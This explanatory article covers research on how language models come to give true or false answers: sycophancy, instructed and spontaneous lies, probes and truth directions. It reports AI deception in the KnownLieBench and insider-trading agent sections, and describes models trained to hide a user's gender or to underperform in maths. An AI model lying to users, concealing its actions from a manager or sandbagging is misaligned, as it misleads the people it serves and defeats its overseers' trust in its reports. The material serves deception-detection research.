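# Tracing how a language model comes to give a true or a false answer

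## What a complete trace from question to answer would contain

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. A chatbot answers a question by running such a model, picking a likely next piece, appending it and running the model again. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computation inside the model on each run. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Some researchers in the field study how a model arrives at true and false answers, and what happens when it gives a false answer to a question it can answer correctly. They have traced parts of this computation, mostly on short factual prompts. Nobody has yet produced a continuous trace, for a large model, from the user's words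 through an assessment of what is true to the choice of a false answer.

### The capital of Australia, layer by layer

A model that correctly answers "Canberra" when asked "What is the capital of Australia?" may answer "Sydney" if the user first writes, "I'm fairly sure the capital of Australia is Sydney." Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this kind of agreement with a user's stated view, even when that view is false.

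Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of similar layers. Before the first layer, the text becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) shows how Gemma processes a prompt as a grid, with one column per token and one row per layer.

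Each layer adds to the stream in two steps. Attention heads come first. These are components that copy and transform information from earlier token positions to the current one, and the output of one head at position i is

Wₒ · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · Wᵥ · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j (an earlier position, or i itself), Wᵥ determines what the head reads from it, Aᵢⱼ is the weight given to position j, and Wₒ determines how the head writes the result to the stream at i. Elhage and colleagues stress that where the information comes from, which depends on A, is separate from what information moves, which depends on the two W matrices. At the last token of the Australia prompt, one head might read from "Australia" while another reads from the "Sydney" in the user's first sentence.

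The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes next. It is the part of a layer that transforms information within one token position. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), a set of university course notes, describes each of its neurons as a pattern detector that adds its own fixed vector to the stream, and adds it more strongly the better the stream matches the neuron's pattern. If the stream already holds both "capital" and "Australia", some neuron could add a vector that points toward "Canberra".

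With rₖ for the stream after layer k, aₖ for what attention adds and mₖ for what the MLP adds, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the process in one line:

rₖ = rₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by an output matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The model then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. If the logit for "Canberra" is well above the one for "Sydney", the model is much more likely to output "Canberra" than "Sydney".

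The stream is a running sum, so each logit is a sum too, apart from the rescaling. A researcher can therefore multiply each component's contribution by the output matrix separately and find how much every head and MLP added to the score of either city. The logit lens, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, applies the same matrix to the whole stream at an intermediate layer to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there. Separating the contributions covers only the last step, from each component's output to the logits. It can show that a certain head raised the score of "Sydney", but explaining why requires finding what earlier layers had put in the stream for the head to copy.

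### Five links

A complete trace would explain the gap between the two logits by following its causes all the way back to the prompt. It helps to divide this chain of causes into five links.

1. Reading the question and its context: registering that the question asks for a capital, that the country is Australia, and that the user has named Sydney.
2. Recalling the answer: getting from "Australia" and "capital" to "Canberra", using associations that training left in the model's weights.
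3. Assessing whether a candidate answer is true: marking "the capital of Australia is Sydney" as false, or as doubtful.
4. Selecting what to say: settling on "Canberra", on "Sydney", or on something vaguer that avoids contradicting the user.
5. Producing the words: raising the logit of the right token at the right moment, and building a grammatical sentence around it.

This division is an aid to analysis, and the model need not work this way. Recall and assessment could be a single process in which "Canberra" gathers more support than "Sydney", with no separate check. Two questions of the same form can also take different routes. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma prompts that ask for the capital of the state or country containing a given city, and read the stream at the last token with a refined version of the logit lens. For American cities, the state showed up before its capital in 92% of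 cases, as it would if the model worked through two steps. For cities elsewhere, the capital showed up no later than the country in 77% of cases, which looks more like a memorised shortcut from city to capital. The links can also occur before the model starts writing. On a question about the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House, "Canberra" was already the top reading at the question mark from layer 25 of 34.

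The case for keeping assessment apart from selection is stronger. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) instructed LLaMA-2-70b-chat to lie about easy true-or-false statements. With their best prompts, it often got less than 5% right, whereas guessing would get about half right. A model could hardly be wrong that often without first estimating which statements are true.

### Truthfulness and honesty

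Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate three properties that an AI system may have, each of them a condition on every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and undeluded is also truthful, because the second and third conditions chain together into the first. It follows that behind any false statement there is a false belief, or a mismatch between belief and statement, or both. For the Australia question, with "represents" in place of the more contentious "believes", the possibilities are these:

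| | Outputs "Canberra" | Outputs "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Represents Canberra as the capital | True and honest: a correct answer | False and dishonest: a lie |
| Represents Sydney as the capital | True but dishonest: an accidental truth | False but honest: a mistake |

A model can plausibly give a true answer by accident. If it wrongly represents Sydney as Australia's capital and follows an instruction to answer falsely, it may well name Canberra.

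"Lie" is a strong word for the top right-hand cell. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of honesty under pressure, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to take it as true. Intent is harder to establish than a mismatch between statement and belief. "Override" is a neutral name for the case in which a model represents the correct answer internally but outputs another.

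A complete trace needs a way to tell what the model believes. Evans and colleagues thought it unclear whether the systems of 2021 had beliefs at all. They expected a good method of ascribing beliefs to identify ones that predict what the system does where it acts competently, and that correspond naturally to the computations that cause its behaviour. Ren and colleagues rely on behaviour alone. They ask the model a neutral question three times, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters, and count a consistent answer as the belief. If the answers vary, they record no belief.

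That procedure works with any model, including those whose internals are secret, but it would have trouble with the user who says "Sydney", because the neutral question establishes what the model represents when nobody has mentioned Sydney, and the user's remark may have changed that. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models defer to a user's false belief through the same generally useful process by which they revise answers in light of information in the conversation, but give the user's word more weight than it deserves as evidence. If so, a model that answers "Sydney" might be honest but mistaken for the length of that conversation. To avoid this problem, Ren and colleagues excluded from their test any prompts that might update the model's belief. Distinguishing a changed belief from a dishonest answer requires evidence from inside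 the model at the time of the answer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that honesty has no operational definition where researchers lack such evidence.

### The working vocabulary

Seven terms recur in nearly all the research.

- A *feature* is a pattern of activity in the model that corresponds, at least roughly, to one concept. One feature might be active wherever the text concerns Australia, another wherever the next word should be a capital city.
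- A *circuit* is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that carries out a behaviour. For the bare question it would include whatever detects "capital" and "Australia", whatever combines them, and whatever raises the logit of "Canberra".
- A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as true or false, from the model's internal activity. After training on many labelled statements, it might score the activity at the end of "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as false.
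- *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average, to see what changes. If ablating one attention head turns the answer "Sydney" into "Canberra", that head had some part in the error.
- *Activation patching* copies internal activity from one run of the model into another to test what it causes. A researcher could run the prompt with "Canberra" as the user's guess, copy the activity of one layer into the run with "Sydney", and see whether the answer changes.
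- *Path patching* is activation patching restricted to one connection between two components. It could show whether a head that copies the user's "Sydney" affects the output directly or only by way of a later MLP.
- *Steering* adds or subtracts a feature or direction while the model runs, to change its behaviour. Subtracting a direction associated with agreement might move the answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra".

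Patching is more selective than ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activity behind a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in" encodes many things, including that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation disturbs all of these, while patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark and so finds only the components whose activity depends on it.

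The direction of copying also matters. Copying activity from a run that yields "Canberra" into a run that yields "Sydney" shows whether that activity is enough to restore the correct answer. Copying in the other direction shows whether the correct answer depends on that activity. The two tests can give different results. If a component needs two inputs at once, restoring only one won't restore the answer, but corrupting either one will break it. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, corrupting one will have no effect, and a researcher may wrongly dismiss that head.

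A head may affect the output through a later component, or it may affect the output directly while the later component only amplifies or dampens the result. Path patching addresses this ambiguity, which ordinary patching cannot resolve. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents the method as a formal way to state and test claims about where in a model a behaviour is located.

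Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation for a given task or dataset. They allow its parts and connections to vary with the input, so the circuit for the Australia question may differ from the one for the same question about Canada. An attribution graph is more specific still and maps how the active features influence each other and the output for a single prompt.

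### Why one link is not enough

A signal that researchers can read in a model may play no part in its answer. Zahedi and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They could read "Texas" at the token "Dallas" and, in later layers, at the last token. They then replaced the state with another one at each place in turn, over 40 pairs of American cities. At the city token, the edit produced the new state's capital in 92% of pairs. At the last token, it did so in at most 8%, and on the Dallas prompt it made the model output "California" instead of a capital. Readings alone would not have revealed this difference. The evidence comes from one small model, one prompt format, and questions that the model answers correctly, but it shows that a model doesn't necessarily use a signal just because researchers can read it. A probe for truth could likewise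 pick up a signal that the model doesn't use to answer.

Conversely, a component or an edit that changes the answer may carry no information about truth. In the same model, pushing the last token's vector along the direction that the output matrix uses to score a word made that word the top prediction for at least 90% of items, from about layer 7 upward. The same push would work as well for "Sydney" as for "Canberra". In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, Arora and colleagues could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions by rescaling one neuron. The neuron's automatically generated description ties it to the word "is" in text about state capitals. The neuron seems to control what kind of answer comes next and to make the answer false only as a side effect.

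A clear internal representation does not always come with a compact circuit. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of different modes of sycophancy, reports that some modes are easy to separate in the residual stream but depend on mechanisms spread widely across the model. It reports that another mode depends on attention heads that are easier to identify.

Suppose the model answers "Sydney" after the user names that city, but a probe still scores "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as false. This is weak evidence of override, because the probe may have picked up information that no later component uses. Suppose also that ablating one attention head brings back "Canberra". That head may only copy whichever city the user names, whether or not the user is right. To connect the two findings, a researcher would have to alter the truth signal, check whether the model's choice of city changes,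 and then find where in the model the user's remark outweighs that signal.

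## Defining the behaviour to be traced

A trace starts with a type of prompt that leads a model to give a false answer even though it holds the correct one. Researchers have studied four main types of false answer, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

### Which false answer to study

An instructed lie, told because the prompt asks for it, is the easiest kind to produce. A researcher can add "Answer falsely" to thousands of questions, then remove it to get a truthful comparison for each. It has not been shown that the model computes a lie in the same way when nobody asks for one. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which the model plays a customer-service agent and the customer is entitled to something, such as a refund. Across 18 models, the average rate of lying was about 69% when the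 prompt told the agent to deny that right, and 24–25% when it only gave a business reason for doing so. With customers who started out distrustful, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 9% of the time without the instruction and 88% with it, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lied 53% of the time without it and 86% with it. The instructed prompt also contained a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction alone may not explain the whole gap. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, also found internal differences between the two kinds of deception.

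A model can agree sycophantically with a user's false claim without being told to lie. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines this behaviour using the user's claim c, the model's answer y and the correct answer y\*. Agreement is sycophantic if y = c ≠ y\* and genuine if y = c = y\*, so cases where the user is right can be compared with cases where the user is wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's false opinion 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

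It is much less clear whether the model overrides a truth it still holds. Shapira and colleagues, who see such agreement as a form of revision, found that models adopt a suggested answer more often as the stated accuracy of its source rises. But in *When Truth Is Overridden*, describing the user as a beginner or as advanced changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4% for any model. This small effect looks less like weighing evidence, although "advanced" is less informative than an accuracy figure.

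Researchers can also train a model to keep a secret. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a "Taboo" model, which gives hints about one word without naming it, and a "User Gender" model, which tailors its answers to the user's supposed gender but does not acknowledge knowing it. Because researchers know the secret in advance, they know what to look for inside the model. The training data never state either secret outright, so the model has to infer it. However, an outsider can sometimes guess the Taboo word from the hints, and the model may have learned only to give certain replies, without any concealed knowledge.

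Spontaneous deception, in which a model misleads without being told to, is the kind closest to what worries safety researchers and the hardest to label. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish conditioned deception, a learned response to a cue, from tactical deception, in which the deceiver acts to influence what someone else believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell the two kinds apart, a researcher has to vary what the other party believes and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

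Role-play also complicates the definition. In one prompt that Smith and colleagues examined, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave false assurances, but surrounded them with descriptions of its own posture and gaze, as if it were writing fiction. Some recent models also rarely lie in these tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lied in fewer than 2% of KnownLieBench cases at every level of customer trust, even when instructed to.

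### The insider-trading agent and four errors of attribution

The best-known case of apparently spontaneous deception comes from Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023). They had GPT-4 play Alpha, a trading agent at a fictional firm that badly needs a good quarter. Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger and can trade on it, though company policy forbids this. If Alpha trades, its manager asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand. Although the prompt contains no instruction to lie, GPT-4 used the tip and then avoided disclosing it.

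*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, examines what such transcripts can establish. They show that GPT-4 can produce a coherent sequence of trading and concealment without being told to lie, and that the wording of the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start, strongly affects how often it makes the trade. They don't show why the model chose the denial.

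A thought experiment with two coins shows how a machine's outputs can look deceitful even if nothing in the machine selects them because they mislead. One coin decides whether the machine prints "I will trade on insider information" or "I will not", and the other whether it prints "I will admit this" or "I will not". A quarter of the time, the machine prints that it will trade and will not admit it. An observer who looked only at outputs would count these cases as deceit, although they arise by chance. Biased coins would make them more frequent, but they would still arise by chance. Shkolnikov names four errors that an observer can make here, and tests for them in two open models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B.

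*Deferred commitment* is the error of treating a later report as proof of an earlier decision. In a guessing game, the model saw ten numbered options and was told to choose one secretly and respond only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice of its own, though the shared state could still lean towards a particular number. When asked later which option it had chosen, the model spread its answers over all ten. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Models can therefore keep track of a secret choice when there is one, but they also report a choice when none was made. Alpha could likewise have invented its explanation of an earlier trade.

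*Selection misattribution* is the mistake of treating a sampled token as the model's preference. Chatbots usually pick the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so they sometimes give a less likely answer. Shkolnikov gave Gemma and Qwen a twenty-line equipment log and asked, for instance, whether it recorded more than five warnings. The sampling rule excluded the false answer in most states, but left it possible in 123 of 480 for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those states, about one in five sampled responses was false. When Shkolnikov then used an external random selector to choose between the answers, it returned the false one about 53% of the time, although the model preferred the true answer in most of the states.

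Scheurer and colleagues sampled GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.9, which leaves considerable randomness, so a single denial in their transcripts might be an unlikely sample. Once sampled, the denial becomes part of the text and influences everything the model writes next. A high rate of denial over many runs is better evidence that denial was the more likely answer, because when only two answers are possible, the one that appears more than half the time has the higher logit. Even then, a token sampled earlier in the transcript may have decided the answer.

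*Utility misattribution* is the mistake of concluding, from a model's real preference for a falsehood, that the model prefers it for the benefit it brings. The model could instead be wrong about the facts, or inclined to answer "no". Testing this requires changing the benefit while keeping the facts the same. Shkolnikov rebuilt the trading scenario so that the report had no effect on the money and a manager, Amy, either already knew about the tip or did not. When Amy did not know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. This is the best evidence in the study that the chance to mislead someone affects the answer. A follow-up meant to show that Amy's beliefs caused the difference was inconclusive.

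Telling Alpha to maximise returns increased Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. Qwen's concealment rose by 9 and 4 points. If the models were pursuing profit, the instruction should have reduced concealment in the second case. However, they failed checks of whether they understood the payoff rules, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they respond to money.

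*Emergence misattribution* is the error of crediting a model with a strategy that came from somewhere else. Shkolnikov compared prompts that supplied only Alpha's role, prompts that added a goal and a reason to conceal, and prompts that also spelled out the tactic of describing the trade as the result of public analysis. Spelling out the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When the models could reason first, and Shkolnikov cut off their reasoning before they committed to an answer, the differences were 36 and 29 points. In this experiment, which was not preregistered, a goal and a motive had much less effect than a ready-made tactic, but models may still be able to devise such tactics themselves.

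Shkolnikov acknowledges that no current experiment rules out the possibility that a model's strategy came from training or the prompt. This limits claims about the model's own goals. It matters less for tracing a circuit, because a mechanism that turns a known truth into a false answer can exist wherever the strategy came from.

### Checking that the model holds the truth

Ren and colleagues checked beliefs with neutral questions, and KnownLieBench includes a similar check. Before each dialogue, the same model reads the policy and the customer's record, with no customer present and no incentive, and decides whether the customer is entitled to the refund. Only cases it judges correctly count towards the rate of lying. An honest control estimates how many false claims the model makes anyway. The check covers only entitlement to the refund, so an invented fee or deadline might still be a mistake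 rather than a lie.

The answer key also needs checking. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026, *Did you lie?*) used a model without the usual refusals to review WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous subjects that other researchers have used to elicit lies. The model flagged about 30% of the questions as mislabelled, ambiguous or lacking a correct option, and manual spot checks suggested a comparable error rate. In one test that used WMDP this way, the model disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies.

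The prompt that elicits the false answer may also change the model's belief, as the user's remark about Sydney might. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to abandon this identity, but not when the prompt told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make its false statements honest.

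Instructed lies seem less vulnerable to this problem. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measures a model's belief in an answer separately from its commitment to defending it. When prompted to give a false answer, three models had mean belief scores between 0.05 and 0.115 for the deceptive answers, and mean commitment scores between 0.21 and 0.52. The models apparently defended answers they still considered unlikely to be true.

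Trained deception is harder to verify, because a model trained to call the sky green might still believe it is blue, might have come to believe it is green, or might produce the sentence by reflex. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of openly available models that others had trained to deceive or hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They then built 13 models of their own from two versions of Qwen, covering seven hidden behaviours. They described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected and lightly edited the model's responses, and trained the model on them without that prompt.

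These models write out their reasoning before they answer. One reasons that it knows the user is female, then tells the user it has no information about their gender. Cooney and colleagues discarded any response whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief. Because they had also trained the models on such reasoning, they needed a separate test that required the belief without asking about it. One question asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", in which the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. Across such questions, the gender models based on the older Qwen version used the trained gender in an average of 60% of cases, and those based on the newer version did so in 78%. Models that had learned to underperform in maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

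They tried four lie detectors on these models: a language model that reads the reasoning, two probes, and a classifier that uses the model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions. For comparison, they also tested the detectors on 31 open models whose prompts contained instructions or other pressure to lie. On those models, all four detectors tended to work better when the model was more capable. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers. Chance is 0.5.

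| Detector | Prompted lies, same base models | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, trained on true statements under honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, applied as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge that reads the reasoning | not compared here | 0.82 |

Part of the judge's advantage comes from how the test set was chosen, because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that show in the reasoning. They call this a form of circularity, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it states is itself lie detection, so a verified test set contains only lies that some method can already detect.

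The other detectors fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in the prompt and did no training, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier scored about 0.5, so they could not detect this type of lie even without training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its later drop. A signal found in prompted lies may therefore be missing or different in a model that has learned to lie.

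### Building and measuring a prompt pair

After choosing a behaviour, a researcher screens for facts the model knows by asking each question neutrally in several wordings and keeping the questions it answers correctly every time. The researcher then builds pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible, so that any difference inside the model has few possible explanations. One method, symmetric token replacement, swaps a token for a similar one and keeps the two prompts the same length. Some pairs for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, differ by a single word.

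A one-word change can still alter two things at once. Changing the user's guess from "Canberra" to "Sydney" changes both the city named and whether the user is right. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) raises this problem with earlier work that contrasted correct opinions with incorrect ones, because the attention heads found in that work probably reflect truthfulness, not the presence of an opinion. More comparisons can separate the two, such as a prompt that mentions Sydney without claiming anything about it, or one that asks for the capital of New South Wales, for which "Sydney" is correct.

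To measure the result, the researcher takes the logits at the position where the answer begins and subtracts:

Δ = logit("Canberra") − logit("Sydney")

A positive Δ means that the true answer is more likely than the false one. With sampling at temperature 1, "Canberra" is e^Δ times as likely as "Sydney", whatever the logits of other words. If only these two answers are possible, the probability of the false one is 1 / (1 + e^Δ). Shkolnikov used this normalised probability in the trading experiments. Both answers should be single tokens; otherwise, the researcher has to compare the probabilities of the complete answers.

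Here is an example with invented logits. Each prompt ends with "What is the capital of Australia? Answer with one word."

| User's opening remark | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Δ | Chance of "Canberra" over "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 98.2% |
| "I think the capital of Australia is Canberra." | 20.0 | 13.5 | 6.5 | 99.8% |
| "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney." | 16.5 | 17.3 | −0.8 | 31.0% |
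| "I once spent a week in Sydney." | 17.2 | 14.9 | 2.3 | 90.9% |

The false opinion lowers Δ by 4.8 compared with no remark. The holiday remark, which only mentions Sydney, lowers it by 1.7, so about 3.1 of the drop seems to come from the opinion itself. Single samples would be misleading here because the model sometimes outputs the less probable answer. It would output "Canberra" in about three draws out of ten after the false opinion, and "Sydney" in about one draw out of eleven after the holiday remark.

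Suppose the researcher copies one head's output from the run with the correct opinion into the run with the false one, and Δ rises from −0.8 to 1.2. Δ differs by 7.3 between the two runs, so the head accounts for 2.0 / 7.3, or 27%, of the difference. But the probability of "Canberra" rises from 31% to 77%, which is 67% of the way to its value in the other run. Most patching effects add up in logits, while probability exaggerates effects near the point where the answer flips, a distortion Heimersheim and Nanda warn about.

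The choice of metric can affect where a researcher thinks a fact is stored. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested factual recall in the older model GPT-2 XL by patching MLPs at different token positions. With symmetric token replacement, the ratio measuring how strongly the effects concentrated on the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference.

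Another limitation of the logit difference is that it compares only two answers, so an edit that makes the model answer "Melbourne" might leave Δ unchanged. Shkolnikov therefore also recorded the combined probability of the two answers, which would fall in such a case. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both the share of predictions that flip and the fractional drop in the logit difference.

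Finally, the researcher sets aside some wordings for evaluation before searching for components. Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors on one pool of system prompts and evaluated them on a different pool of 128. In Shkolnikov's results, the effect of Amy's ignorance depended heavily on wording. For Gemma, the effect averaged 33 points, but it was 59 points for positively phrased questions and 8 for negatively phrased ones. For Qwen, it was 25 points and 1 point. A researcher who used only positive questions would have greatly overestimated the effect, and might have traced a circuit that responds mainly to the form of the question.

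## Finding where the model represents truth

Once the prompts are ready, a researcher can look inside the model for the third link in the chain, some activity that marks "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as false. Most researchers assume this activity takes the form of a truth direction, a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. Projecting the residual stream onto this direction gives each statement a score, which the researcher can track as the model answers.

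### Two ways to compute a truth direction

Both standard methods start with hundreds or thousands of statements that the researcher knows to be true or false. The researcher runs the model on each one and records the residual stream x at one layer and one token. The simpler method takes the average for true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average for false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A new statement gets the score θ · x. The other method, logistic regression, trains a probe that outputs a probability:

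P(true | x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts w and b until the known labels are as probable as possible, and w then serves as the truth direction.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that the difference in means and logistic regression can find different directions. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions. Truth moves a statement by +1 or −1 along (1, 0), while an unrelated feature moves it by large random amounts along (1, 1). The random movements average out, so the difference in means is (2, 0), which points along the truth direction. Logistic regression finds (1, −1), because the unrelated feature doesn't affect a score along that line. That direction classifies statements better but is 45° away from the truth direction. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the difference in means classified about as well as logistic regression,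 and intervening along it had more effect on the model's output.

Researchers often report a probe's success as an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks the statements backwards.

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide which token to read. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two solved examples and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then copied in activity from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one layer and one token at a time. The answer moved towards "TRUE" when they patched the city's name, the end of the statement, including its full stop, or the last token of the prompt. Activity at the city's name probably only identifies the city, and the output matrix already turns activity at the last token into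 words like "true". So they read the stream at the full stop, in layer 15. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, also used the statement's final token. They chose layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where the differences between true and false statements were largest relative to the variation within each group.

### From one truth direction to several

In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, an influential method that needs no labels. It takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and looks for a direction that keeps the two members of each pair far apart. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on labelled affirmative statements and also got high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested both approaches in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* and found that the probes failed to generalise in basic ways. For instance, Azaria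 and Mitchell's network failed on statements containing the word "not".

Marks and Tegmark claimed that sufficiently large models represent truth linearly, but their plots also show how a probe can fail. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter version, both kinds separated in the same direction. One possible explanation is that smaller models represent something like close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, and this association correlates with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in statements like "Beijing is not in China".

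Bürger and colleagues put the problem with negation into a formula. For a statement on a given topic, they model the stream as

x ≈ μ + τg + τsh

where μ is the topic's average, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, and h is a direction that reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly g + h. On a negated statement, where truth contributes τ(g − h), the truth-dependent part of its score is

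τ(g − h) · (g + h) = τ(|g|² − |h|²)

Bürger and colleagues found that models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families represent truth along two directions. The first, g, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements, while the second, h, reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum of g and h, so it can be excellent on those statements but useless on negated ones if g and h are equally long. Training on both kinds allows a researcher to isolate g, which separated true from false statements of either kind with an AUROC of 0.98.

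They also tried their probes on lies that LLaMA3-8B told in role-play. In one scenario, an estate agent denies that a house has pests. The house has termites in one version and none in the other, so almost the same sentence is a lie in the first and true in the second. A classifier based on g, with an adjustment for negation, got 93.8% right on 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. The difference in means got 90.5%, logistic regression 79% and contrast-consistent search 73%. Logistic regression had been slightly ahead on simple statements about new topics, so accuracy on those statements was a poor guide to accuracy on lies.

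This is good evidence for a direction that covers more than one topic, but g does not capture every difference between true and false statements. After Bürger and colleagues removed both g and h from the activity, they could still separate true from false statements about cities, using a direction that did not work for other topics.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specific truth directions coexist. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, and on several kinds of lying. To test for sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and maths questions, first with no context and then after a user had claimed expertise and suggested an answer. They counted a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. In another dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend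 to be a dishonest person. The user expects false statements in that case, so the researchers labelled true statements as lies.

Ying and colleagues' probes each worked almost perfectly on the kind of data they were trained on, with AUROCs above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five ordinary kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on the dishonest-person statements. An ordinary truth probe might well fail to detect the lie when the model sycophantically answers "Sydney" to the Australia question.

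A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. But they suggest that this direction may be a sum of several more specific ones, and the model's residual stream, with 8,192 dimensions, has plenty of room for such a sum. They also warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new types of deception.

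They found that the following measure of similarity predicts how well a probe for one domain, a, will work in another domain whose own probe is b:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

The measure weights the cosine between two probes by Σ, the covariance of the test data, so directions in which the data barely vary have little effect. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The measure is equal to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, so the close fit is less surprising. The result still shows that an ordinary cosine can be low for two probes that mostly agree on real data.

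Steering along the general direction did not make the model more truthful. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along different truth directions and measured how strongly it preferred the correct answer to a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Domain-specific directions raised the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's by 0.05 on average, about a 5% increase in the odds, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Neither kind had much effect on questions where the model initially preferred the wrong answer.

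Chat training also seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes for ordinary truth detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions.

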